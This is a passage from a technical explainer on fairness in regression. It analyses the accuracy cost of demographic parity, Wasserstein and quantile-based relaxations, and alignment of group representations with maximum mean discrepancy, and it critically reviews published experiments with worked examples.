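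Under full parity, $\Delta=0$ and the smallest possible loss of accuracy is $r_0r_1W_2^2$. For two equal groups whose predictions differ by 10 at every rank, this loss is 25, the same as in the earlier penalty example. Because $r_0d_0+r_1d_1=0$, each group's predictions move in proportion to the other group's share.

Suppose the majority makes up 80 per cent of the population and has an average prediction of 10, while the minority makes up 20 per cent and has an average of 6. Suppose also that the two groups' predictions have distributions of the same shape, so the gap is 4 at every rank.

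| Share of gap closed | New averages (majority, minority) | Added error, overall | Added error, majority | Added error, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.8, 6.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 9.6, 7.6 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 9.4, 8.4 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 5.76 |
| 100% | 9.2, 9.2 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 10.24 |

Closing the first half of the gap adds 0.64 to the mean squared error, and closing the second half adds another 1.92. The predictions start at their most accurate values, where a small move adds almost no error, and each further move of the same size adds more than the one before. Closing a share $t$ of the gap in this way adds $t^2$ of the error that closing the whole gap would add, so the first tenth accounts for 1 per cent of the total increase and the last tenth for 19 per cent. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) has the same geometry for relaxed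 constraints, with each group moving a fraction $1-\sqrt\alpha$ of the way to the barycentre, so $\alpha=1/4$ means moving halfway.

The minority's predictions move four times as far as the majority's, so its added squared error is 16 times as large. This happens because the optimum minimises average error over the whole population, and moving a small group's predictions affects fewer people. If the minority were 5 per cent of the population, full parity would add 0.76 to the overall error but 14.44 to the minority's.

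Zhao draws the same warning from the lower bound. The bound on the whole population's error is only the smaller group's share times the Wasserstein distance, so a small minority can lose a lot of accuracy while the overall error barely changes. Zhao suggests averaging the groups' errors with equal weights instead. In the worked case, the common average would then be 8 instead of 9.2. Each group's squared error would rise by 4, so the overall error would also rise by 4, instead of 2.56. The average prediction would fall by 1.2, which could matter to a lender or insurer. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) likewise combines parity with equal risks across groups in regression.

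The weights in the training objective, not parity itself, therefore determine how the added error is divided between the groups. Ordinary mean squared error puts most of it on the smaller group. All these figures measure error against the recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

### Choosing which part of the gap to close

When the gap varies by rank, a developer who allows some of it to remain also has to decide where. Wang and colleagues derive the best adjustment for two groups under three different limits:

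- A limit on $W_1$ subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank and sets it to zero where it was smaller than that amount.
- A limit on $W_2$ multiplies the gap at every rank by the same factor.
- A limit on the largest gap, which they write $W_\infty$, cuts every gap above the limit down to the limit and leaves the others unchanged.

For example, let the gap be 2 throughout the lower half of the ranks and 6 throughout the upper half, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 again. Each rule below halves its own measure.

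| Rule | Gap, lower half | Gap, upper half | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Largest gap | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.47 | 6 | 0 |
| Halve $W_1$ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Halve $W_2$ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.24 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Halve the largest gap | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.55 | 3 | 0.72 |

The $W_1$ rule adds the least error here, but it leaves a gap of 4 among the people with the highest predictions. If the model helps to select top candidates, gaps matter most in that group, so a limit on the largest gap would be better. The differences in added error between the rules are small compared with the 3.2 that full parity adds.

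### Simulations and real data

These formulas assume that the developer knows the best predictor and the exact distributions. Wang and colleagues tested the adjustments on estimated models, using separate samples to learn and test the adjustments. In one simulation with two equal groups, they averaged results over 50 datasets of 2,000 records each. Setting the $W_2$ tolerance to half the original gap removed almost half of the gap on the test records. It raised the error by about a quarter as much as full parity did, as the $t^2$ rule predicts.

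In another simulation, the groups differed most at the top of the distribution. Limiting the largest gap there left about 62 per cent of ranks unchanged in a representative run.

They also simulated three groups with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, average outcomes of 1, 3 and 5, and a noise variance of 1. The test error was 3.67 at zero tolerance, 1.78 when the tolerance was half the largest original gap, and 1.14 when it was the whole gap. With three groups, the increase in error from full parity is the weighted variance of the group averages, which is 2.44 here. The measured increase from full to zero tolerance was 2.53.

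The half-tolerance result shows again why the smallest group moves furthest. The largest gap, between averages of 1 and 5, has to shrink from 4 to 2. The middle group can stay where it is, so the other two must move by a total of 2. Minimising $0.2a^2+0.5b^2$ subject to $a+b=2$ gives a move of 1.43 for the smallest group and 0.57 for the largest. The moves in the simulation, which used a single dataset, were close to these, at 1.58 and 0.54.

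On the Californian income data, full parity between White and non-White adults lowered $R^2$ only slightly because the gap was already small. The gap's $W_2$ was 0.19 on the log scale, so the formula gives an added squared error of at most $0.25\times0.19^2\approx0.009$. The formula is only approximate here because the base model did not use race.

Halving the gap recovered about 61 per cent of the lost $R^2$, less than the 75 per cent expected from the formula. Part of the shortfall comes from converting predictions to estimated ranks and back, which loses a little accuracy even when the gap hardly changes. At the loosest tolerance that required any adjustment, $R^2$ was 0.0008 below that of the original predictions.

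The paper reports only overall $R^2$ for the census results, so it does not show which group lost accuracy. White adults made up about three quarters of the 172,850 records in a three-group version of the analysis, which implies that they were roughly 63 per cent of the full sample. With those shares, the added squared error under the formula would be nearly three times as large for non-White adults as for White adults.

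The three-group version compared White, Black and Asian adults. At every tolerance, the largest gap on the test records was between Black and Asian adults, so comparing each group only with the White majority would have missed it. Aiming for full parity reduced this gap from 0.279 to 0.082 and lowered $R^2$ by 0.0099. Both census analyses used a single split of the data.

Chzhen and colleagues found much larger losses of accuracy on smaller benchmarks when they averaged results over 30 random splits. They applied the rank adjustment to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In each pair below, the first number is for the unadjusted forest.

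| Target | Mean squared error | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in US communities | 0.020, 0.033 | 0.45, 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | 0.046, 0.064 | 0.11, 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | 0.055, 0.070 | 0.55, 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' final grades | 3.59, 4.18 | 0.45, 0.02 |

The law school result is odd because closing a small gap should add little error. Grades there run from 0 to 1. If the predictions stay in that range, $W_2^2$ cannot exceed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.11, and the error that parity must add cannot exceed a quarter of that, about 0.028. For parity alone to add the measured 0.018, the groups' predictions would have to differ mainly at opposite ends of the grade scale. The rise in error therefore probably also comes from other sources, such as errors in the base model or the estimated ranks.

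The same experiment compared the rank adjustment with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which builds the constraint into training. Across five datasets, the rank adjustment gave on average about 12 per cent more error and a 53 per cent smaller Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Chzhen and colleagues present this as a good trade-off, but the two percentages measure different things, and removing the last part of a gap always sacrifices the most accuracy. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same gap and compare their errors.

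### Parity only at chosen quantiles or cut-offs

A developer can require parity only at the scores that decisions depend on, instead of narrowing the gap everywhere. Charpentier and colleagues point out that pay-transparency rules emphasise medians and quartiles, and that lending audits compare approval rates at the cut-offs in use. In one version of their method, the developer fixes both the scores $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and the share of each group that must fall at or below each score. Another version requires only that the share at or below each score be the same for every group. The developer can also apply the constraint across a range of scores.

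The best predictor has a simple form. For a person in group $a$, it returns the value $y$ that minimises

$$r_a\big(y-f^*(x,a)\big)^2+\sum_{m=1}^M\lambda_{a,m}\,\mathbf 1\{y\le z_m\}.$$

The multipliers $\lambda_{a,m}$ are positive or negative penalties for predictions at or below a cut-off, and the method sets them so that each group's share at or below each cut-off meets the parity requirement. A prediction crosses a cut-off only if the move reduces the total penalty by more than the squared error it adds. Predictions far from every cut-off therefore stay the same.

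For example, suppose two groups are of equal size, with predictions spread evenly from 40 to 60 in one and from 30 to 50 in the other. Full parity adds 25 to the mean squared error. If selection rates must be equal only at a cut-off of 45, where the original rates are 75 and 25 per cent, the common rate that adds the least error is 50 per cent. The method moves predictions between 45 and 50 in the higher group down to the cut-off, and predictions between 40 and 45 in the lower group to just above it. This adds 2.08 to the mean squared error.

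But the mean gap falls only from 10 to 8.75. At a cut-off of 50, the selection rates are still 50 per cent and zero. A quarter of each group is now also right at the cut-off of 45, where a tiny change in the score would reverse the decision. Charpentier and colleagues warn of both problems and recommend reporting the chosen points, trying others, and checking errors and the tails of the distribution separately.

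They report that in their experiments on simulated data and the US crime data, constraints at a few points typically reduce accuracy less than full parity does. Their guarantee for new data is weak in these experiments because it includes a term $K^2/N$, where $K$ is the number of values a prediction can take and $N$ is the number of records used to set the multipliers. With 201 values and at most 4,000 records, this term is above 10, while the violation it is supposed to limit can never exceed 1.

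### When the model may not use the label

The adjustments by Chzhen, Wang, Charpentier and their colleagues all need each new person's group label. Zhao's lower bound still applies without the label, because its proof makes no assumption about the model's inputs. The exact formula for the accuracy loss no longer applies, and Chzhen and colleagues left the case without labels to future work. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) covers relaxed parity both with and without the label, and uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

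The best parity model without the group label cannot be more accurate than the best one with it, since a model that has the label can ignore it. The difference can be large, as in a small version of the car insurance example with two groups of equal size. In each group, half the drivers have a true risk of 0 and half have a true risk of 1. A colour score equals the risk in group 0 and the risk plus 1 in group 1.

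With the group label, the model subtracts 1 from the scores in group 1 and predicts every driver's risk perfectly. These predictions satisfy parity, so requiring it doesn't reduce accuracy. Without the label, the best model predicts 0, 0.5 and 1 for scores of 0, 1 and 2, and its mean squared error is 0.125. Group 0 has scores of 0 and 1, and group 1 has scores of 1 and 2, so parity requires the same prediction for scores of 0 and 2. The best model that meets this requirement predicts 0.5 for everyone, which doubles the error to 0.25.

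This example contradicts Zhao's informal claim that parity reduces accuracy more for a model that uses the group label than for one that does not. Zhao's proof does not establish the claim, because it compares the exact drop in accuracy with the label to only a lower bound on the drop without it. The claim does hold in some cases, such as when the outcome is the group label itself and the features carry no information about it. A model without the label then already predicts the same value for everyone, so parity does not reduce its accuracy.

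A developer who cannot use the label at prediction time therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy by training models, for instance by raising the penalty weight in steps and recording the error and the gap each time. The error may even fall at some settings, as it did in Zhao's Law School experiment. The lower bounds allow this when the model without the penalty was not optimal.

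## Aligning representations with maximum mean discrepancy

A developer who has the group label only during training can add a penalty that makes the groups' representations more similar. This penalty has to compare two sets of vectors. Sorting is enough to compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distances between two lists of predictions, but vectors have no natural order. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of vectors, so it works in any number of dimensions.

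### From a kernel to a distance between groups

A kernel $k(z,z')$ is a function that gives the similarity of two representations. (The letter $k$ no longer stands for an adversary.) The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

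Every kernel comes with a family of functions. To build one, place a bump $k(z_i,\cdot)$ at each of several points, multiply each bump by a positive or negative weight $c_i$, and add them up. The squared norm of the resulting function is $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jk(z_i,z_j)$, which is large for functions that are tall or change steeply. The unit ball is the set of functions with a norm of at most 1. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest difference in group means that any function $\psi$ in the unit ball can produce:

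$$\mathrm{MMD}=\max_{\lVert\psi\rVert\le1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)\mid A=1]\Big).$$

An adversary also searches for a function that separates the groups, but here the search has an exact answer. A valid kernel is an inner product, $k(z,z')=\langle\phi(z),\phi(z')\rangle$, for some feature map $\phi$ that may have infinitely many coordinates. Every function in the family satisfies $\psi(z)=\langle\psi,\phi(z)\rangle$. If $m_a=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)\mid A=a]$ is the average feature vector of group $a$, the difference in means is $\langle\psi,m_0-m_1\rangle$. Among all vectors of length at most 1, the one that points in the direction of $m_0-m_1$ makes this largest. Therefore

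$$\mathrm{MMD}=\lVert m_0-m_1\rVert,\qquad \psi^*(z)\propto\mathbb{E}[k(Z,z)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[k(Z,z)\mid A=1].$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the best opponent, and it is just the average similarity to group 0 minus the average similarity to group 1. With a fixed kernel there is no adversary to train. (If the kernel is itself a network that learns to separate the groups, the adversary is back.) Expanding the square removes the feature map altogether:

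$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(Z_0,Z_0')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Z_1,Z_1')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z_0,Z_1)],$$

where $Z_a$ and $Z_a'$ are the representations of two people drawn independently from group $a$.

### Estimating MMD in a training step

With $n_0$ and $n_1$ people in a sample, the simplest estimate replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_b=\frac1{n_0^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)+\frac1{n_1^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z'_i,z'_j)-\frac2{n_0n_1}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z'_j).$$

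This estimate is biased upwards because the first two sums include each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. The unbiased estimate, which can be negative, leaves out the pairs with $i=j$ in those sums and divides by $n_0(n_0-1)$ and $n_1(n_1-1)$ instead.

One training step with the biased estimate looks like this:

```
take a batch of features x, targets y and group labels a
z      = g(x)                                # representations
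error  = mean((y - h(z))^2)                  # prediction error
z0, z1 = z where a = 0, z where a = 1
gap    = mean k(z0,z0) + mean k(z1,z1) - 2 * mean k(z0,z1)
loss   = error + lambda * gap
change the weights of g and h a little to lower the loss
```

Suppose the representations are single numbers, {0, 1} in one group and {1, 2} in the other, and $\sigma=1$. The kernel is 0.607 at a distance of 1 and 0.135 at a distance of 2. The average similarity within each group is $(1+0.607)/2=0.803$, and the average between the groups is $(0.607+0.135+1+0.607)/4=0.587$. The squared MMD is therefore $2\times0.803-2\times0.587\approx0.43$. The unbiased estimate, which omits comparisons of people with themselves, is only 0.04, so those comparisons account for most of the 0.43.

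On average, the biased estimate exceeds the true value by $(1-s_0)/n_0+(1-s_1)/n_1$, where $s_a$ is the average similarity between two different members of group $a$. In a batch of 64 with six minority members, this excess can reach 0.18 even if the groups have identical distributions. The excess also shrinks when the members of a group become more alike, so minimising the biased estimate slightly favours pulling each group's members closer together.

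### Choosing the bandwidth

In the example, the biased estimate simplifies to $(1-e^{-2/\sigma^2})/2$. The table also shows how fast this estimate falls as the second group moves towards the first, which is the gradient that training follows.

| Bandwidth | Squared MMD | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | about $2\times10^{-20}$ |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, the kernel is close to zero for any two distinct points, so the only similarity it captures between the groups is that both have a member at exactly 1. The penalty is large, but moving the other points slightly barely changes it, so training gets almost no information about how to reduce it.

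A wide kernel has a different weakness. When $\sigma$ is large compared with the distances, the Gaussian kernel is approximately $1-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Substituting this into the formula for the squared MMD cancels the groups' variances and leaves

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}[Z_1]\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, the means differ by 1, which gives the 0.01 at a bandwidth of 10. The sets {0, 2} and {1, 1} have the same mean but different spreads, and their squared MMD is 0.35 at a bandwidth of 1 but 0.00007 at a bandwidth of 10. Raising the penalty weight can make up for a small gradient, but it cannot make a wide kernel as sensitive to spread as it is to means.

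Gretton and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, as a compromise between these extremes. In the first example, the median distance is 1. This rule matters more in high dimensions, because distances grow with the number of coordinates. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) explains that the median is roughly $\sqrt{2d}$ for $d$ independent coordinates with unit variance, which is 10 when $d=50$. A bandwidth of 1, which worked well in one dimension, would then give typical similarities of about $e^{-50}$.

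The median bandwidth is a reasonable default. In simulations for *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024), tests with the median bandwidth detected differences about as often as tests with the best fixed bandwidth, while bandwidths of 0.1 and 10 did noticeably worse. But the median can be too wide to detect a difference in variance between groups, according to *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017).

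The best bandwidth also changes during training. The pull between two points at distance $u$ is proportional to $(u/\sigma^2)e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is largest at $\sigma=u/\sqrt2$, so the bandwidth should shrink as the groups approach each other. *Deep MMD Gradient Flow without adversarial training* (2024) uses a similar calculation to justify adapting the kernel when moving generated samples towards a target distribution. A simpler option is to add several Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. The sum is also a kernel, and its squared MMD is the sum of the individual kernels' squared MMDs.

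### What alignment guarantees for predictions

If the kernel is Gaussian, a true MMD of exactly zero means that the representations have the same distribution in each group. Every head that uses them therefore satisfies demographic parity, including one that someone else trains later for another task.

Training never reaches exactly zero, so the useful guarantee is for small values. If the head $h$ belongs to the kernel's family of functions, its mean gap is

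$$\big|\mathbb{E}[h(Z)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[h(Z)\mid A=1]\big|=|\langle h,m_0-m_1\rangle|\le\lVert h\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}.$$

For example, if the head has a norm of 5 and the MMD between the groups' representations is 0.1, the mean gap is at most 0.5. This bound applies only to the groups' average predictions, not to their full distributions.

The Gaussian family also excludes the most common head, the linear head $w\cdot z+b$, because functions in the family are bounded by $|h(z)|\le\lVert h\rVert$, while a linear head can grow without limit. The matching kernel for a linear head is the linear kernel $k(z,z')=z\cdot z'$. Its MMD is the distance between the groups' mean representations, and the mean gap is at most $\lVert w\rVert$ times that distance.

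A head outside the family can magnify a small difference. Dividing the representations in the example by 100 makes the groups {0, 0.01} and {0.01, 0.02}. With the bandwidth still at 1, the squared MMD falls from 0.43 to 0.0001. But if the head's weight becomes 100 times as large, the predictions and the gap stay the same. Recomputing the median distance during training would prevent this, because the bandwidth would shrink with the representations. It would not help if one small coordinate encoded the group and the others stayed large.

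*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. It adds an MMD penalty with a weight of 10 and a fixed Gaussian kernel, and trains in batches of 64. It then rescales the representations to the range from 0 to 1. If training has shrunk the representations, this also enlarges any remaining difference between the groups. Developers should therefore measure the gap in the final predictions rather than rely on a low penalty.

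### From the fair autoencoder to MMD-B-Fair

In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) introduced an early version of this penalty for fairness. Their autoencoder gives the sensitive attribute to the decoder, which reconstructs the record, so there is less need for the representation to encode it. Group information can still leak into the representation when the outcome is correlated with the group, so they add the MMD penalty to remove it. For more than two groups, they compare each group with the pooled sample and add up the penalties.

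The model was tested on three classification tasks. On the Adult census data, with age as the sensitive attribute, the penalty considerably reduced the difference in favourable predictions between age groups. An older method had an even smaller difference and higher accuracy, but a random forest could recover the group from that method's representations. The results on hospital admissions are little use for judging accuracy, because only 15 per cent of patients were admitted and every model seemed to predict "not admitted" for everyone.

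Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, replace the MMD in the penalty with the power of a statistical test, meaning the probability that the test detects a difference between the groups. The test divides the sample into $b$ blocks, calculates the squared MMD in each block and averages the results. At the 5 per cent level, its power is approximately

$$\Phi\Big(\sqrt b\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V}}-1.64\Big),$$

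where $V$ is the variance of a single block's estimate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With no difference between the groups, the power is 5 per cent, the rate of false alarms. Training lowers this power for the sensitive groups and raises the power of a second test that distinguishes the target classes. It also minimises an ordinary classification loss.

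Using power puts both tests on the same scale from 0 to 1. When Deka and Sutherland instead minimised the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, the penalty overwhelmed the classifier, producing perfectly fair representations but predictions no better than chance. They use a grid of kernel bandwidths and penalise the one that most reveals the group, because a single kernel could miss group information encoded at another scale.

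The experiments compared the method with four others on three classification datasets, averaging over ten runs. On criminal records and health insurance claims, it did about as well as the best competitor. On the Adult data, the version that aligns groups within each target class did better than all four. However, income and gender are strongly related in the Adult training records but independent in the test records. A perfect predictor would satisfy parity on that test set, so the result shows robustness to a change in the data but provides little evidence about how much parity reduces accuracy.

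Deka and Sutherland tested the claim about later heads in a transfer experiment. They trained representations of health records to predict a mortality index, with age as the sensitive attribute. They then fitted ordinary classifiers, with no fairness penalty, to these representations for five other medical conditions. The table shows the averages of the five results.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (percentage points) |
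|---|---|---|
| MMD-B-Fair, whole groups | 69.9 | 21.0 |
| MMD-B-Fair, within target classes | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| sIPM (a distance based on sigmoid functions) | 71.5 | 28.7 |
| LAFTR (one adversary) | 66.4 | 47.7 |
| CFAIR (two adversaries) | 66.0 | 34.9 |
| FCRL (an information penalty) | 60.1 | 1.5 |

Exact alignment of whole groups would have made the gap zero for every classifier, so the 21-point gap shows how far approximate alignment can fall short. Surprisingly, aligning groups within target classes left a smaller parity gap than aligning whole groups, the version designed for parity. Deka and Sutherland say that whole-group alignment works poorly when the target and the sensitive attribute are strongly correlated, because it then has to merge the sensitive groups while keeping apart target classes that contain almost the same people.

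### Does removing the group make a model fair?

The main objection to alignment is that it can remove information the model needs and create new disparities. The classification counterpart of Zhao's lower bound is that, under parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in their base rates.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, using five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They compared an ordinary model with one that aligned whole groups and one that aligned groups separately within each outcome class. For the main comparison, they widened the difference in base rates by deleting half the positive cases from whichever group had fewer. Several better-known methods had left too much group information behind, so they aligned the groups with fair normalizing flows, invertible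 networks that make it possible to calculate each group's density.

Each cell below lists results for the ordinary model, whole-group alignment and within-class alignment, in that order. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The equalized-odds gap measures how much error rates differ between the groups among people with the same outcome. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how far the average prediction is from the average outcome.

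| Data | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.23, 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.23 |
| US crime rates | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.55, 0.29 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 |
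| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.20 |
| X-rays, oedema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.07 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.05 |

Whole-group alignment brought the parity gap to 0.05 or less in every case, but the calibration gap grew in all seven. On the Adult data, the aligned model's predicted probabilities were on average 12 percentage points too high for women and 11 points too low for men. The equalized-odds gap grew in four cases and shrank in three. The deletion of positive cases does not fully explain these results, since whole-group alignment still gave an AUROC of 0.71 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.27 on the full Dutch data.

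The researchers tested MMD only in a side experiment, with one training run per setting. The five settings lowered the AUROC for oedema from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82. The AUROC of classifiers trained to recover the patient's sex fell from 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. MMD can therefore remove most of the group information, but only one of the five settings met the researchers' criterion for success.

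Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer whole-group alignment to alignment within classes. That is too strong for a developer who wants demographic parity, since whole-group alignment achieved it and within-class alignment left parity gaps of up to 0.40. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model is fair in other respects because its representations hide group membership.

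A developer who needs parity in only one prediction may lose less accuracy by aligning the final score instead of the whole representation. On the Dutch data, both approaches gave a parity gap of 0.01, but the AUROC was 0.81 for aligning the score and 0.71 for aligning the representation. Other disparities were similar between the two.

Alignment within outcome classes had the smallest equalized-odds gap in six of the seven cases and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. But the paper's summary figures for this method don't match its run-by-run results. For Adult, the summary lists an equalized-odds gap of 0.08, while the three individual runs have gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, all worse than the ordinary model's. The two sets of figures match for whole-group alignment, so the evidence for its effects is firmer.

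Within-class alignment has an advantage over whole-group alignment when the proportions of positive and negative cases change after training. A group's overall distribution of representations is a mixture of its positive and negative cases, so changing the proportions can make the groups' overall distributions diverge even if each class remains aligned. When the researchers trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with very unequal ones, the parity gap under whole-group alignment rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap under within-class alignment fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

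On the Dutch data, penalizing the squared differences between the groups' average scores within each class brought those differences to zero. The equalized-odds gap still stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 because the shapes of the score distributions differed.

### Conditioning on a continuous target

The outcomes in this study are classes, so the researchers could compare the groups separately for positive and negative cases. In regression, there is no ready-made sample of people from both groups at a single outcome value, such as an income of $43,150.

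The simplest remedy is to divide the target into bins and calculate an MMD within each bin. Narrow bins contain too few people. With ten bins, a batch of 100 that includes ten minority members has on average one minority member per bin. If the bins are wide, the MMD also penalises legitimate differences between the groups. Suppose the representation is the true income, and in the bin from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars one group averages 45,000 and the other 55,000. The representation treats people with equal incomes identically, yet the MMD within the bin is positive, so the penalty would push the network away from perfect predictions.

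Another approach compares pairs of representation and target. It uses the product of two kernels, $k(z,z')\,l(y,y')$, so two people count as similar only if both their representations and their targets are close. Gretton and colleagues use such product kernels to measure dependence between two variables. To compare groups this way, the developer would first have to reweight one group so that its targets have the same distribution as the other group's, because otherwise the penalty would also measure the difference in targets. After reweighting, and with Gaussian kernels, the MMD is zero only if people with the same target value have the same distribution of representations in both groups.

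The weight for a person with target $y$ is the ratio of the two groups' densities at $y$, which the developer has to estimate. These weights become very large where one group is rare, so a few people can dominate the penalty, just as a few extreme odds dominated the density-ratio measure of fairness. Where one group has no members, for instance at the highest incomes, the developer cannot tell from the data whether the model treats people from the two groups equally when they have the same outcome.

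## Matching the distributions of predictions

A developer who needs parity in only one set of predictions can put the penalty on the predictions themselves. This is easier than aligning representations because sorting is enough to calculate a Wasserstein distance between two lists of numbers. For two groups of $n$ people each, the squared distance is

$$W_2^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(z_{(i)}-z'_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

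where $z_{(i)}$ and $z'_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest predictions in the two groups. Sorting takes about $n\log n$ steps and also supplies the gradient. If there are no ties, a tiny change to one prediction leaves all the ranks alone, so the derivative is $2/n$ times the difference between that prediction and its partner. In the earlier example with predictions (2, 4, 9) and (1, 5, 6), the partner of 9 is 6. The derivative there is 2, so training lowers the 9. The partner of 4 is 5, the derivative is −2/3, and training raises the 4. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gives no such guidance, because moving one prediction slightly usually leaves the largest difference between the curves exactly as it was.

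A matching penalty is also harder to evade when it applies to predictions. A network can lower a penalty on representations by shrinking them and enlarging the head's weights to compensate, but shrinking the predictions raises the prediction error.

However, matching distributions does not control which member of a group gets which prediction. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) gives an example in which a model predicts job candidates' skill from their college grades and age group. For younger candidates, skill equals the grade. For older ones, it equals work experience, which the model cannot observe. Grades and experience are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. The most accurate model predicts the grade for younger candidates and 0.5 for every older one. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate model that matches the distributions spreads both groups' predictions evenly from 0.25 to 0.75,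 and the mean squared error rises from 0.042 to 0.063. The older candidates' predictions then depend on their grades, which are unrelated to their skill, so high salary offers within that group are effectively random with respect to skill.

### From equal means to whole distributions

The weakest penalty is the squared mean gap, $(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$, which takes one pass through the data to compute. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2013 paper by Calders and colleagues as one source for the mean gap. Agarwal and colleagues group that paper with methods for linear least squares that impose only a few constraints, such as zero correlation between the prediction and the sensitive attribute. With two groups, zero correlation is equivalent to equal mean predictions.

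Wei and colleagues extend equal means to kernel regression, where each prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training records. There the developer can calculate the whole trade-off curve from two models. Let $g^*$ be the ordinary least-squares model and $g_0$ the most accurate model with equal group means. The best model that keeps a share $\alpha$ of every group's original gap is

$$g_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,g_0+\alpha\,g^*,\qquad L(g_\alpha)=L(g^*)+(1-\alpha)^2\big(L(g_0)-L(g^*)\big),$$

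where $L$ is the mean squared error. Halving the gaps therefore adds a quarter of the error that closing them would add, the same rule as for full parity. The method handles several sensitive attributes at once, but the model takes them as inputs.

A stronger penalty, $(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2+(\sigma_0-\sigma_1)^2$, also compares the spreads of the predictions. It uses standard deviations rather than variances so that both terms have the same units. The penalty equals $W_2^2$ when both groups' predictions are normally distributed, and it never exceeds $W_2^2$ otherwise. In the worked example, the penalty is 1.61 and $W_2^2$ is 3.67, because the distributions also differ in shape, which means and standard deviations don't capture.

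Sorted Wasserstein penalties also cover these shapes, but $W_1$ and $W_2$ treat large and small gaps differently. The gradient of $W_1$ has the same magnitude for every pair of predictions, however far apart they are, so it can close small gaps completely while large ones remain. The gradient of $W_2^2$ grows with the distance, so it acts most strongly on large gaps.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* contrasts $W_2^2$ with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that a prediction falls in any given set. Suppose the groups are equally large and the model has the group label. Under the $W_2^2$ penalty with $\lambda=0.25$, the gap in every matched pair halves. Under total variation, closing a gap of $g$ adds $g^2/4$ to the pair's error, while leaving it open adds a penalty of $\lambda$ regardless of its size. With $\lambda=4$,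 the best model closes every matched gap below 4 and leaves every gap above 4 unchanged. The largest disparities therefore remain, which is hard to defend if they prompted the work.

### Sinkhorn divergence and kernel distances

Finding the best pairing is much more expensive for vectors than for numbers. The Sinkhorn divergence approximates it with a blurred matching. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the weight moved from $z_i$ to $z'_j$, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the weights of the individual people, usually $1/n_0$ and $1/n_1$. Then

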